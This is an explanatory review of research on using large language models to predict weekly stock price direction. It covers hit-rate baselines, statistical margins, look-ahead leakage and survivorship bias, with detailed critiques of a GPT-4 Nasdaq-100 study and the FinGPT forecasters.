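# Predicting weekly stock direction with large language models: approaches, reported accuracies and pitfalls

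## What weekly direction prediction is and how it is scored

Weekly direction prediction means predicting, at the end of one week, whether a stock's price will be higher or lower a week later. Since about 2023, researchers have tried it with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Much of the information that moves share prices is published as text, and an LLM can read far more of it than an analyst can. It is hard to test whether this reading helps predict prices.

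### The task and its inputs

Weekly direction prediction means forecasting whether a stock will close higher or lower five trading days after the last trading day of a given week. The forecaster answers "up" or "down" and may use anything public at the time of the first closing price. Studies differ in a few details that change the result. Some measure from the next morning's opening price, because a forecast made after the close can't be traded at the closing price. Some score the stock against an index, so that "up" means it beat the S&P 500 (an index of about 500 large US companies), which removes the effect of the market's general rise. Few use exactly one week. *PriceSeer* (2026), a test of LLMs on current prices, covers horizons of 3, 5 and 10 trading days, and other studies predict the next day or three to six months ahead.

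The usual inputs are news, past prices, and company fundamentals such as sales, profits and debt, which US companies report in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The benchmark in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is a fairly typical recent example. In it, a model makes decisions on 56 large US stocks after every fifth market close. For each stock, the prompt lists the returns over the last 1, 5 and 21 days, several indicators computed from past prices, a news score, and at most three headlines from the last 72 hours.

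The simplest way to use an LLM on this material is to prompt it, either with no worked examples (zero-shot) or with a few (few-shot), and take its answer as the forecast. Researchers who have data on past weeks and their outcomes can fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on examples of this one task. They can also use the LLM only to score each headline, for instance from very bad to very good for the company, and pass the scores to a trading rule or an ordinary statistical model. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also covers models that work on prices alone, converting each day's return into a symbol and predicting the next symbol as an LLM predicts the next word, and systems in which several LLMs take roles such as news analyst and risk manager.

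### Why any edge should be small

Economists have reason to doubt that weekly direction prediction will work well. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) calls a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business explains that competition produces this efficiency, because traders who notice a sign of higher future value buy the stock and raise its price until it fully reflects that information.

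Fama sorted tests of market efficiency by type of information. Weak-form tests check whether past prices help anyone to earn more than a fair return. Semi-strong tests check whether prices adjust properly to public information such as earnings announcements, and strong-form tests check whether some investors profit from information that others lack. An LLM can earn more than a fair return from past prices only if the weak form fails, and from news and filings only if the semi-strong form fails. In 1970 Fama found no important evidence against either form. Fama also called efficiency "an extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. It can hardly be, because if prices already contained all information, nobody would earn anything by gathering it, and people would stop. So some edge may well exist, but it should be small.

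Recent data on the timing of news support this. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) measured price moves around 4.57 million articles on roughly 3,000 US stocks, after subtracting the part explained by each stock's usual link to the market. Around earnings news, prices moved 1.41% in the direction of the news over the six trading days up to and including publication. Over the next five trading days, the period that matters to a weekly forecaster, they moved 0.04% the other way. Part of the early move is an artefact, because journalists write about price moves that have already happened. Keeping only the first report of each story reduced the early move to 1.02% and did not change the conclusions about the days after publication. Between the sixth and the twentieth day after publication, stocks still drifted a further 0.22% in the direction of earnings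 news and reversed by 0.18% after news of product launches, compared with similar stocks in neutral news.

Wang found a rank correlation of 0.004 between a stock's news score and its return over the next five days, relative to a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two orderings agree. It can be converted to a hit rate, the share of up-or-down forecasts that turn out right. If the signal and the return are normally distributed and centred on zero, a correlation of ρ gives a hit rate of 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.004 therefore gives 50.1%, and 0.05 gives 51.6%. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which a wealth management firm showed people the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and let them bet on the S&P 500. They were right 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of them lost money.

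However, several studies convert news into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, and find that these predict returns, in one case up to 18 months ahead. They usually interpret this as evidence that prices absorb news slowly. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) breaks such forecasts into their components and gives reasons to doubt that interpretation. Most of the next-day predictability came from the type of event, such as an analyst downgrade, and a plain average of past returns after each type of event forecast better than the embeddings did. The next-day predictability also faded quickly. At long horizons, much of the predictive power came from information about the firm that was already in older coverage, which may only mean that some kinds of firm earn higher returns than others. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Any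 test of market efficiency also tests an assumption about what the stock should have earned, so a failed test does not show which of the two is wrong.

### Hit rate and base rate

The standard score for direction forecasts is the hit rate, which many papers call directional accuracy. It ignores how far prices moved and what trading costs. Stocks rise more often than they fall, so 50%, the expected score from flipping a coin, is usually the wrong baseline. Fama's theory allows for this upward drift in an efficient market, because investors expect a reward for holding something risky. A more natural baseline is simply holding the stock.

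A better benchmark is the base rate, which is the share of cases with the more common outcome and therefore the accuracy of always predicting that outcome. If 56% of the stock-weeks in a test (one stock in one week) were rises, always predicting a rise scores 56% without using any data, and a model that scores 55% does worse than this rule. A base rate of 56% is realistic for an index. The S&P 500 rose in 56% of all four-day periods between May 1971 and May 2024, according to E*TRADE's *Post-Memorial Day trading patterns* (2026). Single stocks are more volatile but have a similar average gain, so their base rate tends to be closer to 50%, though it depends heavily on the period and the choice of stocks.

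*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) shows how misleading raw accuracy can be. It fine-tuned TimesFM, which is a forecasting model for number series rather than an LLM. An early version appeared to reach about 80% accuracy at a horizon of 128 trading days, roughly six months, but this was based on only about 45 test windows. On a much larger set of stocks, the model scored 62.6%, while "always up" scored 70.4%. At eight trading days, closer to a week, the model scored 55.9% and "always up" 68.4%. Cheung therefore reports excess accuracy, the hit rate minus that of "always up" on the same cases. In a stricter test across three successive periods, the fine-tuned model showed no reliable gain over "always up" at any horizon. At 128 trading days, it fell 8.1 points short on stocks from the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 and 1.7 points short on S&P 500 stocks.

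A model's accuracy depends on how often it predicts "up" as well as how often stocks rise. If a model with no skill predicts "up" in a share u of cases, and stocks rise in a share b of cases, its average accuracy is ub + (1 − u)(1 − b). When b is 56%, a model with no skill averages 50%, the same as a coin flip, if it predicts "up" half the time, and 53.6% if it predicts "up" four times in five.

"Always up" is harder to beat, because the model has to be right on more than half of the falls it forecasts, although only 44% of cases in the example are falls. When the model forecasts a rise, it makes the same forecast as the rule, so only its forecast falls can make their hit rates differ. If it forecasts a fall in a share d of cases and is right in a share q of those, its hit rate minus the rule's is d(2q − 1). Some authors, including Cheung, also report balanced accuracy, the average of the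 hit rate on actual rises and the hit rate on actual falls, which is exactly 50% for "always up".

LLMs seem to forecast few falls. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, logged daily Buy and Sell calls on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026 and scored them at a horizon of about a month. Claude issued 1,089 Buys and 20 Sells. By the formula above, its hit rate must be within 1.8 percentage points of the rate from always buying the same stocks on the same days. The models could also answer Hold instead of making a call. When Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all issued a Buy, the price rose more often than across all stocks and days in the record, by 8.6 percentage points in calm markets and 7.0 after a fall. That advantage comes from which stocks and days the models picked, and Zhang reports it before adjusting for the possibility that the chosen stocks simply respond more strongly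 to the market.

### How much of a hit rate is luck

The standard error of the hit rate is its typical distance from the true value. For n independent forecasts, each with probability p of being right, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. Ten stocks over 50 weeks make 500 forecasts, so with p near one half, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the 95% margin is ±4.4 points.

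Stocks are not independent, however. If the whole market drops in a week, a model that forecast ten rises may get eight or nine wrong because of that one event. Studies that test teaching methods on whole groups of students have the same problem, because students in a group resemble one another. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* (Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard correction, the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation within it. For stocks, each week is a group. With k stocks a week and a correlation r between their outcomes, n forecasts carry as much information as n/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, a number called the effective sample size.

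Put r at 0.2 in the example. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, the 500 forecasts shrink to 179, and the margin grows to plus or minus 7.3 points. A measured hit rate of 60% would then be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 53% to 67%. The same calculation for other test sizes gives these margins, in percentage points:

| Stocks per week | Weeks | Margin if independent | Margin if r = 0.2 |
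|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | ±13.9 | ±13.9 |
| 10 | 50 | ±4.4 | ±7.3 |
| 100 | 50 | ±1.4 | ±6.3 |
| 10 | 250 | ±2.0 | ±3.3 |
| 100 | 250 | ±0.6 | ±2.8 |

Adding stocks helps much less than adding weeks. As k grows, the number of independent forecasts per week approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.2 even 500 stocks a week count as fewer than five independent forecasts. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports a mean absolute correlation of 0.219 between the hourly returns of 51 stocks, equivalent to about 4.6 independent assets. The formula needs the correlation between up-or-down outcomes, which is lower than the correlation between returns. If returns are normally distributed, 0.219 becomes about 0.14. But a tenth of the pairs had a correlation above 0.44, which becomes 0.29, so 0.2 is a reasonable guess for a test on ten companies from related industries.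 The correction applies in full only when a model forecasts the same direction for every stock, because some of the common movement cancels when it forecasts a mix of rises and falls.

Asking several models does not solve this problem either. In the record of Buy and Sell calls, the errors of the three LLMs had a correlation of 0.96, so by the same formula the three voters count as only 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03 independent ones. Overlapping forecasts reduce the effective sample size further. A study that forecasts the next five days on every trading day collects five times as many forecasts as a weekly one, but neighbouring windows share four of their five days. To account for events that fall on the same day, Kargarzadeh and colleagues use a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how much a result varies. They redraw whole trading dates instead of single events, so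 that stocks that moved together stay together.

By the same formula, a study needs about 1,070 independent forecasts for a true hit rate of 53% to be 1.96 standard errors above 50%. Ten stocks a week at r = 0.2 are equivalent to only 3.6 independent forecasts, so the test would take nearly 300 weeks, or almost six years. Published tests are far shorter. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on LLM trading. The median test window is 12 months among the 69 papers that state one, and of the 54 that state how many assets they used, 20 used ten or fewer.

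### Backtests, live tests and leakage

A backtest runs a forecasting method on past dates as if nothing later were known. Look-ahead leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecast, and a simple date-matching error can cause it. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline about good earnings or a raised outlook, and bets on a fall after bad ones. When headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade on 2026 data (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). When each headline was held back until its publication time and the trade was placed at the next opening, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which calendar matching had paired with prices from before their publication.

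Text can also reveal the outcome directly. Zhang and Zhang point to posts that state the price move itself, and to datasets that researchers split at random, so that a post written two days after an earnings report helps to "predict" the price move on the day of the report. An LLM may also remember the outcome from its training text. A live test therefore uses only dates after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, and ideally uses forecasts that the researchers recorded before the outcome. Wang's benchmark covers January to November 2026. That whole period is live for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cutoff is July 2025, but only part of it is live for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose cutoff is February 2026.

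The audit of LLM trading papers included 75 with a trading test. The test period fell after the main model's training cutoff in 24 of them and did not in 22. The other 29 gave too little information to tell.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes the resulting problem, which is that long backtests mislead because the model has read about the period, while the period after the cutoff is too short for reliable conclusions. Wang's 2026 period has 217 trading days, or about 43 weeks. By the formulas above, at r = 0.2, a weekly hit rate over those weeks has a margin of error of at least 6.7 points, however many stocks the test includes. *DatedGPT* (2026) tries to avoid this problem with a series of models, each trained only on text up to a strict date, so that every later date is a fair test. Those models are small, and their results may not carry over to the large commercial models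 that people ask about stocks.

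## Prompting GPT-4 with weekly news summaries: the Nasdaq-100 study

*Harnessing LLMs for Temporal Data* (Yu, Chen and Lu, 2023), from Amazon, was one of the first studies to forecast exactly one week ahead with an LLM. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to forecast the returns of the companies in the Nasdaq-100, an index of about 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Its best version got the direction right 66.5% of the time. By the formula that links correlations to hit rates, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.50 between forecast and return, compared with 0.004 over five days for Wang's news score. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is of interest mainly as history and as an example of a very high figure that readers can examine in detail.

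### From news stories to a forecast

Yu and colleagues downloaded daily prices from Yahoo Finance and sorted each stock's weekly percentage change into one of 12 bins, each with its own code. U1 means a rise of up to 1%, U2 a rise between 1% and 2%, and so on to U5, with U5+ for anything above 5%. D1 to D5+ cover falls in the same way. A price history becomes a string such as "U2 D1 U5+ U3", which an LLM can process as text, and the model forecasts by choosing one of the 12 codes. The coding discards information, since gains of 6% and 30% get the same code. Zhang and Zhang warn that methods of this kind are sensitive to the number of bins and where their edges fall, and that settings that suit one model may not suit another.

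The researchers used Google's Custom Search interface, which lets a program run Google searches, to collect the top five news stories for each stock each week. For 100 stocks over 52 weeks, that is up to 26,000 stories. GPT-4 wrote a summary and a list of keywords for each story, then condensed each stock's summaries for the week into one. The researchers did the same with five stories a week about the economy and financial markets.

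GPT-4 also supplied the background material. It wrote a short profile of each company, with factors that might push the share price up or down. It also chose the worked examples for the few-shot version, in the sense that the researchers asked it for the three Nasdaq stocks most similar to the one in question. For Apple, a typical answer was Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and the prompt for Apple then included examples from those three companies. Shortened and reworded, the whole prompt looks like this:

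GPT-4 forecasts a stock's return for the next week, for example AAPL's, by choosing one of 12 codes, from D5+ (down more than 5%) to U5+ (up more than 5%). The prompt contains a company profile with positive and negative factors, followed by company news, economic news and a price code for each of the past eight weeks. It also includes the same material for three similar stocks as examples. Along with the return, GPT-4 has to write next week's news summary and its keywords. The summary should explain the return and not simply repeat the past. The prompt ends with "Can you reason step by step before finalizing the output?"

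GPT-4 therefore had to predict next week's news as well as the price, and the predicted news served to explain the forecast. Only one version of the prompt included the last line, which asks for chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering).

The paper's example is Apple in the week of 1 May 2023. Without the last line, GPT-4 forecast U1. With it, GPT-4 listed developments for and against the stock, noted that Wall Street expected a strong earnings report, and raised its forecast to U2. Apple's earnings beat expectations on 4 May, and the stock finished the week at U3. GPT-4's written reasoning mistakenly describes a D1 in the price history as "a single day" of slight decline, although each code covers a week.

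Yu and colleagues scored the explanations with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, against GPT-4's summaries of the news that followed. The best weekly summaries scored 0.24 for single words on a scale from 0 to 1. Word overlap can't show whether the stated reasons had anything to do with the forecast. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not check the explanations for invented facts.

The researchers also fine-tuned Open LLaMA, a freely available model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on weekly and monthly examples from June 2017 to June 2022. Before fine-tuning, it mostly repeated parts of the prompt. In their set-up, it could take prompts of only about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 8,000 for GPT-4, so they had GPT-4 condense every prompt first. The Open LLaMA results therefore also depend on how well GPT-4 condensed the prompts.

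### The reported hit rates

The test covered 100 stocks over the 52 weeks from 6 June 2022 to 4 June 2023, for a total of 5,200 weekly forecasts. The researchers compared the LLMs with three baselines. The simplest always forecasts the bin that was most common in earlier weeks. ARMA-GARCH is a standard statistical model that forecasts the next return from the latest return and the latest forecast error, and also tracks how volatile the price is. Gradient-boosted trees are a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. The tree model used about 300 numbers per case and no news. Most of the numbers described daily prices and trading volumes over windows of 2 to 90 days, and the rest covered the company's sector and past earnings.

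| Method | Weekly hit rate | Weekly, exact bin | Monthly hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent past bin | 50.7% | 16.4% | 51.4% |
| ARMA-GARCH | 52.4% | 11.1% | 50.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 60.8% | 26.4% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 64.5% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 65.8% | 32.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4, few-shot, step by step | 66.5% | 35.2% | 69.5% |
| Open LLaMA, fine-tuned | 62.2% | 26.5% | 60.1% |
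| Open LLaMA, fine-tuned, step by step | 64.7% | 30.7% | 62.2% |

Most of the improvement over the baselines came from using GPT-4 itself. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised its weekly hit rate by 1.3 percentage points, and asking it to reason step by step added 0.7, or about 36 of 5,200 forecasts. Yu and colleagues describe the second gain as "a few points", which fits the monthly results better.

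The exact-bin column is harder to believe than the hit rates. A forecast in the right bin also has the right direction. The best version got the direction right 66.5% of the time and the bin right 35.2% of the time, so 53% of its correct directions were also in the correct bin. For the most-frequent-bin rule, the share is 32%. That is also the best a forecaster who knew only the direction could do if weekly returns were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, because 32% of rises would then exceed 5% and no other bin would hold as many. Knowing which stocks are calm and which are volatile would help, and GPT-4 could infer some of that from eight weeks of codes, but it would still have needed to know a good deal about the size of next week's moves.

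Sampling error doesn't explain these results. If the 5,200 forecasts were independent, the margin on 66.5% would be ±1.3 points. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between stocks, which seemed reasonable earlier, they count as about 250 independent forecasts and the margin widens to ±5.9 points, which still leaves the result far above 50%. But the differences between the LLM versions are all smaller than that margin, and the paper has no test on paired forecasts that could show whether they are real. The monthly results cover 13 four-week periods, and by the same calculation the 69.5% has a margin of about ±11 points.

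One year is also a short test period. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) recommends at least three years of data for daily trading, which produces five times as many decisions as weekly trading. The same paper criticises LLM studies that test only a handful of famous stocks, such as Tesla and Amazon. Yu and colleagues avoided this by testing the whole index.

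### What GPT-4 could have known

The study's best feature is its timing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ends in September 2021, nine months before the first test week, so the model probably did not see many of the outcomes in training. It may have seen some, because a footnote in the report says the training data contain "a small amount of more recent data". Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, also cite cases of models giving specific information about events after their stated cutoffs.

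Still, a small amount of later text is unlikely to cover 100 stocks week by week. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the original version can't have been trained on anything about roughly the last 11 weeks of the test. A separate hit rate for those weeks would have been an easy way to check whether GPT-4 was recalling outcomes, but the paper doesn't report one. The argument applies only to GPT-4, because the researchers give no cutoff for Open LLaMA, which came out in 2023.

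The news is a more serious problem because it may include information from after the forecast date. A live forecaster would have searched each Sunday for the stories available that day. Yu and colleagues built their history of weekly news from a search engine and describe no archive of what it would have returned at the time. Kong and colleagues explain that filtering by date doesn't solve this, because search engines rank pages partly by clicks, links and importance that build up later, and publishers edit pages without changing the original date. They cite work in which searches limited to documents from before 2020 still returned content shaped by the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

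If ten articles about a company appear in one week and one reports a takeover rumour, its search ranking may later depend on whether the rumour was true. If the takeover is announced the following week, people link back to the article, and a later search may place it among the top five. If the rumour proves false, the article ranks lower. GPT-4 then reads a selection of news that already reflects what happened next, even though every article is dated correctly. This could raise the hit rates of every GPT-4 and Open LLaMA version and could explain their whole lead over the tree model, which had no news. Running GPT-4 on prices alone would have shown how much of the result depended on the news, but the researchers did not report such a run.

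The worked examples could leak in a similar way. An example needs an outcome to be useful, and Yu and colleagues do not say which weeks the outcomes came from. If Apple's prompt included Microsoft's result for the target week, it would contain information about how the whole market had moved. Any such leak can't have mattered much, because the zero-shot version had no examples and still scored 64.5%.

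### A stock list from the end of the test

The researchers used the list of Nasdaq-100 members from 1 June 2023, three days before the test ended, for the whole year. Nobody could have had that list in June 2022. This creates survivorship bias, the distortion from sampling only companies that did well enough to still be there at the end. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers on LLMs in finance and found that only 1.2% discussed this bias.

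Bloomberg's *Rivian, Warner Bros. Discovery to Be Added to Nasdaq 100* reported that six companies would join the index and seven, including DocuSign, Match Group and Baidu, would leave on 19 December 2022, 28 weeks into the test. The annual change follows market value, so companies tend to leave after their shares have fallen and join after they have risen. The June 2023 list therefore omits some recent losers and includes some winners from before they joined. That raises the proportion of rises in the sample, which helps any model that mostly forecasts rises.

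Survivorship bias can inflate returns substantially. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) measured it for an index of 250 small Indian companies over nine years. Buying the current members appeared to earn 26.17% a year, while including all 1,437 companies that had ever been members gave 21.23%. For mutual funds, *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a smaller estimate of 0.9% a year.

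The effect on a weekly hit rate is much smaller. If all six newcomers were still members in June 2023, 168 forecasts (3.2% of the total) were for those stocks in the weeks before they joined. Even a hit rate 20 points higher on those forecasts than on the rest would raise the overall figure by only about 0.6 points. The extra 5% a year in the Indian result is about 0.1% a week, which raises the share of rising weeks by less than one point for a stock whose weekly moves have a standard deviation of 5%. The stock list is a flaw in the test, but it can't explain a hit rate of 66.5%.

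The same list probably biased the training data more. Yu and colleagues fitted the baselines and fine-tuned Open LLaMA on data from 2017 to 2022, using companies that were in the index in 2023. Many more companies join and leave the index over such a long period, so the models learned from a group in which success was unusually common. This would push them towards forecasting rises, which could have helped or hurt in the test year depending on how often stocks rose.

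### No always-up baseline

The paper does not report how often stocks rose during the test, although *S&P 500 Stock Price Prediction Using Technical, Fundamental and Text Data* (2021) had already recommended judging models by their improvement over one that always predicts a rise.

The missing baseline would probably not change the result much. If weekly moves have a standard deviation of 5%, a stock that gains 20% in a year rises in about 53% of weeks. To rise in 66.5% of weeks, a stock would have to gain about 2% in an average week, which would roughly triple its price in a year. The Nasdaq-100 lost 33% in 2022 and gained 54% in 2023, and the test year ran from mid-2022 to mid-2023, so the typical stock gained far less than that. The gap between GPT-4 and a proper baseline may be a few points narrower than the table shows, but most of it would remain.

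The most-frequent-bin rule is a poor substitute for the base rate because it can predict either a rise or a fall. For volatile stocks the most common bin is usually U5+ or D5+, and Yu and colleagues do not report how often the rule chose each. If it nearly always chose U5+, its 50.7% accuracy would be close to the base rate.

### The tree model's 60.8%

The tree model's weekly hit rate of 60.8% may be the best reason to doubt the whole table. The model had no news inputs that could leak outcomes and no memory of the period, yet its hit rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 between its forecasts and the returns. Its forecasts came mostly from past prices and volumes, which should be almost useless under the weak form of market efficiency.

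Other tests of tree models give mixed results. *Online reviews can predict long-term returns of individual stocks* (2019) fitted boosted trees to ten indicators from weekly prices and scored 47.08%, against 51.59% for chance, over a horizon longer than a week. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) tested several methods on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, over 800 trading days. LightGBM, the package that Yu and colleagues used for their trees, scored 52.82%, and always forecasting a rise scored 52.57%. Two other tree methods reached 58.45% and 61.20%, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 71.09%. These forecasts were for a single day, so they are weak evidence about predicting the next week.

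One possible explanation is the definition of a weekly return. Yu and colleagues define it in one place as the change from the beginning to the end of the week, and in another as the price change "between this week and last week". If the second phrase meant a comparison of weekly average prices, part of the answer would be known in advance, which could raise the scores of both the trees and the LLMs. For example, if a stock rises late in the week and closes on Friday well above its average for that week, next week's average will probably be higher too, because next week starts from Friday's price. If the price moves completely at random and each average uses five daily closes, the part of the change already known on Friday has a correlation of 0.59 with the whole change, which gives a hit rate of 70% without any forecasting skill. Nothing in the paper shows that the researchers used averages,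 and the first definition is the more natural one.

The score's name allows another explanation. Yu and colleagues call it "binary precision" and describe it as the ability to predict "Up" or "Down" correctly, which is a hit rate. In machine learning, however, precision usually means the share of "up" forecasts that turn out right, ignoring "down" forecasts. The two can differ widely. In the same-day benchmark, LightGBM had an accuracy of 52.82% and a precision of 62.87%. Their description fits the hit rate better, and they also use "accuracy" to explain the matching score for exact bins, but they give no formula.

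The researchers may also have adjusted their prompts using the test data. An earlier version of the paper, *Temporal Data Meets LLM* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), appeared on 19 June 2023, 15 days after the last test week, with the same results table. It describes the prompt as "empirically tweaked", and neither version mentions a separate period for trying out prompts. Keeping the best of five equally good prompts would inflate the score by about 1.2 standard errors on average, or 3.5 points here, if the prompts' errors were independent. Prompts for the same model in the same weeks produce many of the same errors, so the inflation would be much smaller, but it could still exceed the 0.7 points gained from step-by-step reasoning.

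### Later use of the method

Later papers have cited and adapted the method more than they have tested it. *From Deep Learning to LLMs* (2025), a survey of AI in investment, presents the study as evidence that fine-tuning a public LLM can give competitive results and mentions none of the problems above. *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (2025) adapts the study's approach to a newer model, ChatGPT 5, and asks it for a seven-day outlook for Bitcoin from a chart of the previous 90 days. Because this covers a single asset and uses no news, it can't confirm or refute the result for stocks.

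Yu and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether the method would work on other indices, such as the S&P 500 or the Russell 2000, which covers smaller companies. A proper replication would use the index members and the news as they stood on each date, and would cover several years after the model's training cutoff. It should also include the tree model, because if that model's accuracy fell to about 50% on clean data, the original figures for GPT-4 were probably inflated too.

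## Fine-tuning an open model on news, prices and fundamentals: the FinGPT forecasters

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an open model mainly to compare it with GPT-4, whereas the FinGPT project uses fine-tuned open models as its forecasters. FinGPT is a family of freely available finance language models from the AI4Finance Foundation, a US nonprofit. The foundation argues that financial information goes out of date too quickly to keep training large models from scratch. It estimates that fine-tuning an existing model costs less than $300, compared with about $3 million to train BloombergGPT, Bloomberg's finance model, from scratch. Researchers from the project have also tested weekly forecasts and reported a hit rate of 63.0%.

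### The Forecaster and FinRobot

The foundation released FinGPT-Forecaster in November 2023. A user enters a ticker symbol and a date, then chooses how many past weeks of news to include and whether to add financial ratios. The model returns lists of positive developments and potential concerns, and a forecast for the following week, such as "up by 1-2%", with a paragraph of analysis.

The Forecaster is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The project's team fine-tuned it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is cheap because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of new ones. Yang (2024), the project's founder, estimated in *FinGPT Forecaster* that a LoRA run on a larger Llama 2 model costs about $66. The Forecaster's training data covered the most recent year for the 30 large US companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average.

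Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FinRobot*, built the same model into a platform of AI agents (LLM programs that carry out tasks in several steps) and called it Market Forecaster. They also describe a Chinese-market version trained on data from 50 large companies on the Shanghai exchange. They credit the model with "robust generalization abilities across various stock symbols" but report no hit rate. Yang's talk includes a similar claim, also without a figure. The model's own page, AI4Finance Foundation's *fingpt forecaster dow30 llama2 7b lora*, has only instructions for loading it.

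The FinRobot paper has two sample forecasts from late January 2024, for the chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese liquor company Kweichow Moutai, but no test. Both forecasts were for a rise of 0–1%, and the paper doesn't give the outcomes. The reasoning in the samples is weak. The Nvidia answer cites the company's balance sheet as a strength and then lists its high debt ratios as a concern. The Moutai answer treats liabilities of 17.98% of assets as a sign of heavy debt, although that is low for almost any company.

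### Explanations written from the answer

In *FinGPT*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used FinRobot's way of organising the data as a baseline and tested whether they could improve on it. They used a newer Meta model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model forecasts next week's price change by choosing one of the 12 codes that Yu and colleagues used, from D5+ to U5+. Its input combines a company introduction, the previous week's prices, recent news and quarterly fundamentals.

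The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the several hundred or more worked answers they needed for fine-tuning, each with a forecast and an analysis. For each past week, they gave GPT-4o the information a forecaster would have had, together with the price move that followed. In the paper's example, on Apple in November 2023, they asked for two to four of the most important factors for and against the stock. They then told GPT-4o "let's assume your prediction for next week" is a rise of 1–2%, and asked for an analysis that supports this. GPT-4o also had to present the prediction as a conclusion from the analysis, not as one of the reasons. The researchers then deleted the price move from the prompt and trained Llama 3 to produce GPT-4o's answer from what was left. Training took 162 minutes on one graphics processor.

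Using the outcomes this way is legitimate for the forecast. Every method that learns from past data learns from past outcomes, and Llama 3 does not get the next week's price move in the test. The explanations are more of a problem. If a stock rises 1.5% because the whole market rose, the prompt still requires GPT-4o to explain the rise mostly from news about the company. If the stock had fallen, GPT-4o would have written the opposite analysis from the same articles. Wang found almost no link between news scores and five-day returns, so the news probably has little to do with the move in most weeks. Llama 3 therefore learns to write plausible explanations of price moves from examples, many of which probably give the wrong cause.

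The order of the answer may also weaken the forecasts. The lists of positive developments and concerns come before the prediction, and an LLM learns to predict each word from all the words before it. GPT-4o was given the outcome when it wrote the lists, so they are probably slanted towards it, for example with stronger positive points in weeks when the stock rose. During training, Llama 3 can then predict the outcome from this slant, which is much easier than learning how news relates to prices. In a real forecast, Llama 3 has to write the lists itself, and its prediction follows whatever slant they have.

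It is unclear how much this matters. One test would be to train a second model on the 12 codes without the explanations and compare the hit rates. Another would be to have GPT-4o write the two lists before giving it the outcome. Liang and colleagues report neither.

Liang and colleagues score the explanations with ROUGE, the measure of word overlap that Yu and colleagues also used. The single-word score was 0.450 for the baseline and 0.472 for the best version. The reference texts were presumably GPT-4o's analyses, so the score would measure how closely Llama 3 imitates explanations that GPT-4o wrote with hindsight. Liang and colleagues say that a precise evaluation would still need human judgement.

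### Daily prices, clustered news and delayed fundamentals

The baseline prompt gives only the change in price over the previous week, for example that Apple went from $175.75 to $185.70. The first improvement, which the researchers call high granularity, adds the closing price and return for each day, and an instruction that some news affects the price for only a day or two and other news for longer. The idea is that if good news came out on Tuesday and the price jumped on Wednesday, the model should be able to infer that the market has already reacted.

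The second improvement deals with the amount of news. Liang and colleagues say an active stock can have more than 200 articles in a week, many of them about the same events. They download headlines and summaries from Finnhub, a financial data service, convert them into embeddings, and use the program BERTopic to cluster them by subject.

The researchers keep only the article closest to the centre of each cluster. If the average similarity between pairs of articles in the cluster is above 0.6, they also record the number of articles and the dates they span. Otherwise, they don't trust the grouping and record a size of 2, whatever the real number. When a week has fewer than six coherent clusters, they add up to four of the looser ones. In the prompt, they tell the model that larger clusters attract more attention and are likely to affect the price more, and that recent topics matter more.

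Cluster size is a reasonable measure of how far a story has spread, but it may also reflect past price moves, because journalists write about those too. A stock that falls 8% on Wednesday will have a large cluster of articles about the fall by Friday, but that cluster is little help in predicting the following week.

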